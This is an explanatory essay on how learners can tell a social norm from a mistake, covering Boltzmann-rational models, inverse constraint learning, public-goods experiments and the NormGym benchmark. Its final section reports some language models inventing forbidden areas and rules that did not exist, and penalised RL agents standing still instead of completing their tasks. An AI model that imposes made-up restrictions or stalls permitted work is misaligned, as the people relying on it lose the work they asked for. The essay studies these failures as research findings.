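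If the demonstrator always takes the best permitted path, any path with a higher reward must break a constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. CF-KKT used this argument to infer the forbidden regions in four simulated mazes. The overlap between the inferred and true regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data containing possible violations. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints spent 35% to 97% less time in violation than those trained with ICSDICE's.

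Zhang and colleagues don't expect real demonstrators to be perfect, and they treat the rule as an approximation. When the task is to tell norms from errors, though, the rule amounts to assuming an infinite β. In Scobee and Sastry's formula, p for a worthwhile short cut then approaches 1, and one detour is overwhelming evidence of a ban. This works for a courier who never makes mistakes, but a courier with β = 3 who makes 80 choices between ordinary streets, where the faster street saves a minute each time, will choose the slower one by mistake about four times. If CF-KKT's imagined alternatives included the faster streets, it would treat the ones the courier passed up as forbidden.

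## Evidence that separates a norm from a mistake

A courier's detour round a lawn looks the same whether the courier is following a norm or has missed the turning. CF-KKT avoids this problem by assuming that the demonstrator never errs. A learner that can't assume this also needs evidence from the courier's other choices and from how other people behave.

| Sign | Independent errors | A norm | What else could cause the norm's pattern |
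|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The courier's route varies from day to day | The courier goes round again and again | A habit, a bias or a taste |
| Place | Departures occur wherever little is at stake | Departures occur only at lawns | A wrong map, or something distracting near lawns |
| Cost | Departures are rare once the detour is long | Departures stay common until the detour costs about as much as breaking the norm | A strong dislike of grass |
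| Other people | Other couriers err in other places | Other couriers go round too | A shared bias or an obstacle |
| Reactions | Nobody minds a crossing | Somebody objects | One resident's private annoyance |

Cost needs some care, because people also break soft norms more often when more time is at stake. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the log-odds of a detour are −βΔ without a norm and β(c − Δ) with one, so each extra minute lowers both by the same amount. With β = 1 and a penalty of 4:

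| Extra minutes for the detour | Goes round, error only | Goes round, soft norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 27% | 95% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% |

Both columns fall as the detour gets longer. The gap between them is widest at two minutes, where the detour is long enough to make an error unlikely but still much shorter than the four-minute penalty for breaking the norm. The learner can also estimate both β and the penalty from the same record, which it couldn't do with a single lawn, if it has seen enough lawns of different sizes and knows how long each detour takes. The steepness of the fall gives β, and the detour length at which the courier goes round the lawn half the time gives the penalty.

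Departures that occur only at lawns could still be errors if the courier is careless there. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) that gives each state its own reliability. A learner with this model could describe the courier as attentive on streets and careless near lawns, though a low β can also mean that the model lacks a feature. But carelessness alone can't make the slower route more than 50% likely, so if the courier goes round nine lawns in ten, there must be some other reason.

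### Repetition

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, once the learner knows the reward and β, a person's past choices give no information about their next one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. The model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence.

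Their alternative assumes that a person settles on a whole policy and then sticks to it. The probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the person can expect from following π. A second parameter, α, sets how consistent people tend to be before the reward comes into it. At α = 0.2, the value that Laidlaw and Dragan used in their main experiments, most policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Each observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies, and so changes the prediction of what the person will do next.

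With one lawn, a policy is the courier's probability of going round it. If β = 1, α = 0.2 and the reward is counted per delivery, the predicted probability of a detour rises from 33% at the start to 95% after four detours in a row. The standard model still gives 27% at that point.

Real tasks have too many policies for this calculation, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it. They train a neural network that takes the state and a vector of random numbers as input, and each vector produces a policy. The training favours policies that earn a high return and differ from one another. They then sample 50,000 policies, record how each behaves, and train another network on these recordings to predict the next action from earlier ones. Neither step uses human data, but both require a known reward.

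The researchers tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model, using less than three minutes of a player's recorded actions, did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games. The Boltzmann-rational model did poorly partly because players were standing still in most of the recorded actions. It did better when the researchers left those out, but still predicted less accurately than the other two.

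Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside each model of a person. Partners trained with the new model cooperated better with a simulated human in every kitchen. Letting a partner remember the human's earlier actions made little difference, although learning from those actions was the model's main advantage in prediction.

The model treats a consistent departure as *systematic suboptimality*. Laidlaw and Dragan attribute the consistency to causes such as biases, muscle memory and limited computing resources, but a person following a norm would behave just as consistently. They leave reward inference to future work. A learner that used the model to infer rewards could predict the courier's detours very well and still classify them as a bad habit.

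Allowing for habits also removes most of the evidence for a norm. If errors are independent and β = 1, four detours in a row have a probability of 0.5%, so the run provides 5.3 nats of evidence for a hard norm. Under the policy model, the same run has a probability of 22%, because some couriers would always go round, and the evidence falls to 1.5 nats. Even a hundred detours would provide only 2.2 nats. With prior odds of 1 to 100 for the norm, the learner needs 4.6 nats to favour it, so it would never do so from watching this courier pass this lawn, however many times it watched.

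### The same detour by different people

A second courier provides much better evidence than another month with the first. If each courier forms habits independently, there is no reason for their habits to agree. Suppose the learner sees twenty detours round the same lawn and no crossings, and calculates the evidence for a hard norm with the same settings as before:

| Who made the twenty detours | Evidence against independent errors | Evidence against personal habits |
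|---|---|---|
| One courier, twenty times | 26.3 nats | 1.9 nats |
| Five couriers, four times each | 26.3 nats | 7.7 nats |
| Twenty couriers, once each | 26.3 nats | 22.2 nats |

If the detours could be habits, it matters a great deal which courier made each one, though it wouldn't if the only alternative to a norm were independent error. Without the couriers' names, the learner can't tell one courier's habit from a shared norm. This is another reason to pool observations of several agents, as the newcomer in the orchard did, provided the learner also records who did what.

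Agreement between people also makes personal tastes a less likely explanation. It is evidence of a common cause, but that cause might not be a norm. Couriers who work for the same firm may follow the same outdated map, and most people share some biases. Some routines, such as brushing one's teeth, are also common without being norms.

### When somebody objects

Objections help show whether a norm exists. Suppose that when someone crosses the lawn, a passer-by objects 30% of the time if there is a norm and 3% of the time if there isn't. One objection provides ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of evidence for the norm, while a crossing without an objection provides 0.3 nats against it.

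Neither number depends on the courier's β or on how long the detour takes. Enforcement could therefore reveal norms that take little effort to follow and have little visible effect on behaviour. Letting people out of a lift first is weak evidence of a norm, but a glare at someone who barges in is much harder to explain without one. However, somebody has to break the norm first. If every courier stays off the grass, the learner never observes an objection, and a record that contains only the demonstrator's movements will omit any objections that do occur.

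In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) studied how people combine these signs by showing 200 American participants two illustrated stories. In the first, about a possible obligation to return trays, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, about a possible prohibition on littering, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

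In each story, some participants estimated how likely a norm was, how likely each character was to want something, and how each would act with and without the norm or the desire. Tan and Ong put these estimates into causal models and calculated what someone should conclude after seeing the characters act. They then compared the results with the conclusions of a separate group of participants:

| Causal model | Assumption | Correlation, trays | Correlation, litter |
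|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | The norm affects desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Norms and desires affect actions separately | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | The norm affects actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire only | The norm plays no part | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | Desires play no part | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again if the onlooker then objected. Their estimates rose even though only one character objected and that onlooker might personally have wanted a clean street, which the models allow for. The full model reproduced these changes well in both stories.

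The tray results count against the claim that people need the concept of a norm to draw such conclusions. The desire-only model matched people's judgments as well as the full model did, with a correlation of 0.944 for each. Someone could apparently explain the tray story just by assuming that people like returning trays, which is a false preference if a norm is the real reason. In the litter story, the full model matched judgments much better, with a correlation of 0.934 against 0.772 for the desire-only model. Tan and Ong suggest that prohibitions more often conflict with what a person wants, which makes the norm's separate influence easier to see.

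They also compared participants' initial estimates directly. In both stories, participants thought a norm would change what people wanted, and would change what people did even if their desires stayed the same. These answers support the full model more clearly than the correlations for trays do. Participants already knew a good deal about trays and litter, and many were certain of the norm before anyone acted. Their belief could rise only a little when they saw someone comply, so the study is better evidence about how people respond to violations and objections than about how they learn from a courier who always complies.

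### Kindness or confusion

Economists face the same ambiguity in public-goods experiments, where each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common fund. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) put students in groups of five and gave each of them 60 tokens a round. A token kept was worth one cent to its owner, and a token contributed was worth half a cent to every member of the group. A player who only wants money and makes no mistakes therefore contributes nothing.

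Mistakes in this game can go in only one direction, as in the lawn example. A player who misunderstands the game appears generous, just as a courier who misjudges the routes past a lawn appears to respect it. Andreoni tried to separate generosity from confusion by removing the reason to be generous. He ran three versions of the game, each with 40 players and ten rounds, and reshuffled the groups after every round.

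| Version | Pay depends on | Players learn their rank | Tokens contributed | Players contributing anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Earnings | No | 44% | 72% |
| RegRank | Earnings | Yes | 23% | 57% |
| Rank | Rank in the group | Yes | 13% | 26% |

In the Rank version, the player with the highest earnings in the game received 95 cents and the one with the lowest received 65. A contribution moved other players ahead without increasing the total payout, so Andreoni counted anyone who still contributed as confused. More players contributed in RegRank, and he counted the extra contributors as kind. Still more contributed in the Regular version, which differed from RegRank only in that players didn't know their rank, so these extra contributors could have been either kind or confused. Averaged over the rounds, 43% of cooperative players were kind, 33% were confused and 23% could have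 been either, so kindness explained between 43% and 67% of cooperation.

These percentages count players. If we count tokens instead, almost half of the contributions are ambiguous, and the range for kindness widens to 23–72%. Andreoni's rule also misclassified at least one player as confused. This player, in the Rank version, understood the game and kept his tokens for the first half, then gave them all away to "give others a chance".

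In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) included a version of the game in which no other person could benefit from a player's contributions. Twenty people played in ordinary groups of four, while another 32 each played with three computers. These 32 knew that their partners were computers and that nothing they did would change the computers' contributions. They still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. If people are equally confused in both settings, confusion accounts for 54% of contributions in the ordinary game.

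Confusion explained roughly half of cooperation in both experiments, but the researchers differed on why cooperation declined over the rounds. Andreoni found that confusion's share of cooperation fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last. He suggested that many players learned how the game worked, tried to cooperate and then gave up when others didn't. Houser and Kurzban found that contributions to the computer groups fell faster than those to human groups, so a decline in confusion was enough to explain the whole trend. However, they kept the same groups together for all ten rounds, which may have made kindness last longer than it did among Andreoni's reshuffled players.

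Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, cite two earlier experiments in which contributions jumped back up when the players heard that there was time for another session. This is hard to explain by learning alone. They also object to Andreoni's method, because paying by rank creates a different game, in which people may make different errors.

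Their model combines kindness and error in one formula. Each player values their own earnings plus *a* times everyone else's, and chooses a contribution with probability proportional to exp(value/μ). This is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1/μ. If contributions were only errors, group size wouldn't matter, because a contributed token would cost the player the same amount in any group. If players care about each other, they should contribute more in larger groups, where each token benefits more people.

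In the experiments that Anderson and colleagues analysed, when each player got back 30% of what they put in, average contributions rose from 6% in groups of four to 23% in groups of ten and 58% in groups of forty. The best fit to the data was a = 0.067, which means a player would give up about 7 cents for others to gain a dollar, and μ = 0.026 dollars, which means every 2.6 cents of lost value makes a choice about 2.7 times less likely. But group size had no such effect when players got back 75%, which the formula doesn't explain.

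Raising the return on contributions usually both lowers the cost of giving and increases the benefit to others. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the cost and the benefit separately. Their 32 participants each made ten decisions about 25 tokens without learning what anyone else had done. In groups of four, participants gave 4.9 tokens on average when each token cost the giver 3 cents and brought each of the others 2 cents. They gave 10.7 when the cost fell to 1 cent, and 10.5 when the cost stayed at 3 cents but the benefit to each of the others rose to 6 cents. Errors could explain the first increase, because people make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less, but not the second, because the cost to the giver was the same.

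A researcher could test the courier in the same way, by keeping the detour at one minute and changing only whether the norm applies. One lawn might be in front of a private house and the other in a park where everybody sits on the grass. If the courier goes round the first 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, no single error rate explains both, and the learner can detect this without knowing β. A general dislike of grass or a habit of staying on pavements would affect the courier's choices at both lawns, so this comparison can rule out those explanations, which a long record from one lawn cannot do.

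Subtracting one percentage from the other assumes that errors are equally common in both conditions. Some norm-following may also persist where the norm doesn't apply. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that some people may have contributed to the computer groups to avoid looking greedy to the experimenters, which their method would count as confusion. These experiments also can't show how much of the remaining cooperation is due to norms. Andreoni's "kindness" covers altruism, the pleasure of giving and social custom, and Anderson and colleagues' number *a* measures concern for other people's earnings, which someone could have without following any rule.

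### Language models in an unfamiliar community

NormGym, the benchmark in which a newcomer joins a simulated community, lets a learner observe most of these signs at once. Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms for it, so that a language model couldn't rely on manners it had already learned. Twelve restrict where agents may go, eleven restrict how or when they move, sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and eleven govern how agents share doors, seats or space. During the learning phase, at least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see the community's sanctions without incurring them.

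Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people to play under 25 of the norms. People succeeded in 88% of tests, counting only the best human performance on each norm. The best model succeeded in 55.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. The human result shows that a person can learn most of the norms from the same evidence, but it doesn't show how well a typical person would do.

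The models' beliefs hardly improved after they watched other agents comply. This may be partly reasonable, since an agent would have made many compliant moves anyway. But the models also learned less from other agents' sanctions than from their own, which this reason can't explain because both were public. The stronger models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 of the 200 steps and then levelled off, while their violations continued. The human players more often reported relying on watching others, or on others' behaviour and their own violations equally.

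NormGym shows a similar failure to learn norms from compliant behaviour. However, the agents use no explicit Boltzmann-rational model of the people around them, so NormGym doesn't test whether an assumption of random error causes the failure.

The models also made the opposite mistake of inferring rules that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues split each model's final beliefs into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm. In one run, Opus 5 correctly worked out that the queue had to bend to the left, but it also added an exit route and several forbidden areas that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct.

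A shared habit without sanctions could also confuse a model. In one such test, the real norm was a ban on leaving by the bottom door, but the researchers also gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit of pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. The pauses resembled a norm because all the other agents repeated them, and the only evidence against this was that no agent was sanctioned for moving without a pause.

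Direct penalties weren't enough for a simpler learner either. Li and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement learning agents for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one type of agent reached all its goals in the familiar café. With a penalty of 20 for each violation, a penalty of 5 for each collision and a reward of 10 for each goal, it reached only 10.7% of its goals and stood still on 55% of its steps. Standing still avoided many penalties, but the agent completed its task without a violation in only 8% of tests.

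Fine-tuning a small language model raised its accuracy at judging whether another agent's move broke an unfamiliar norm from 53.4% to 79.9%, but the model still never completed the full test of norm learning without a violation. Also training it to choose permitted actions raised its success rate on the full test from 0% to 13.7%, though its beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents.
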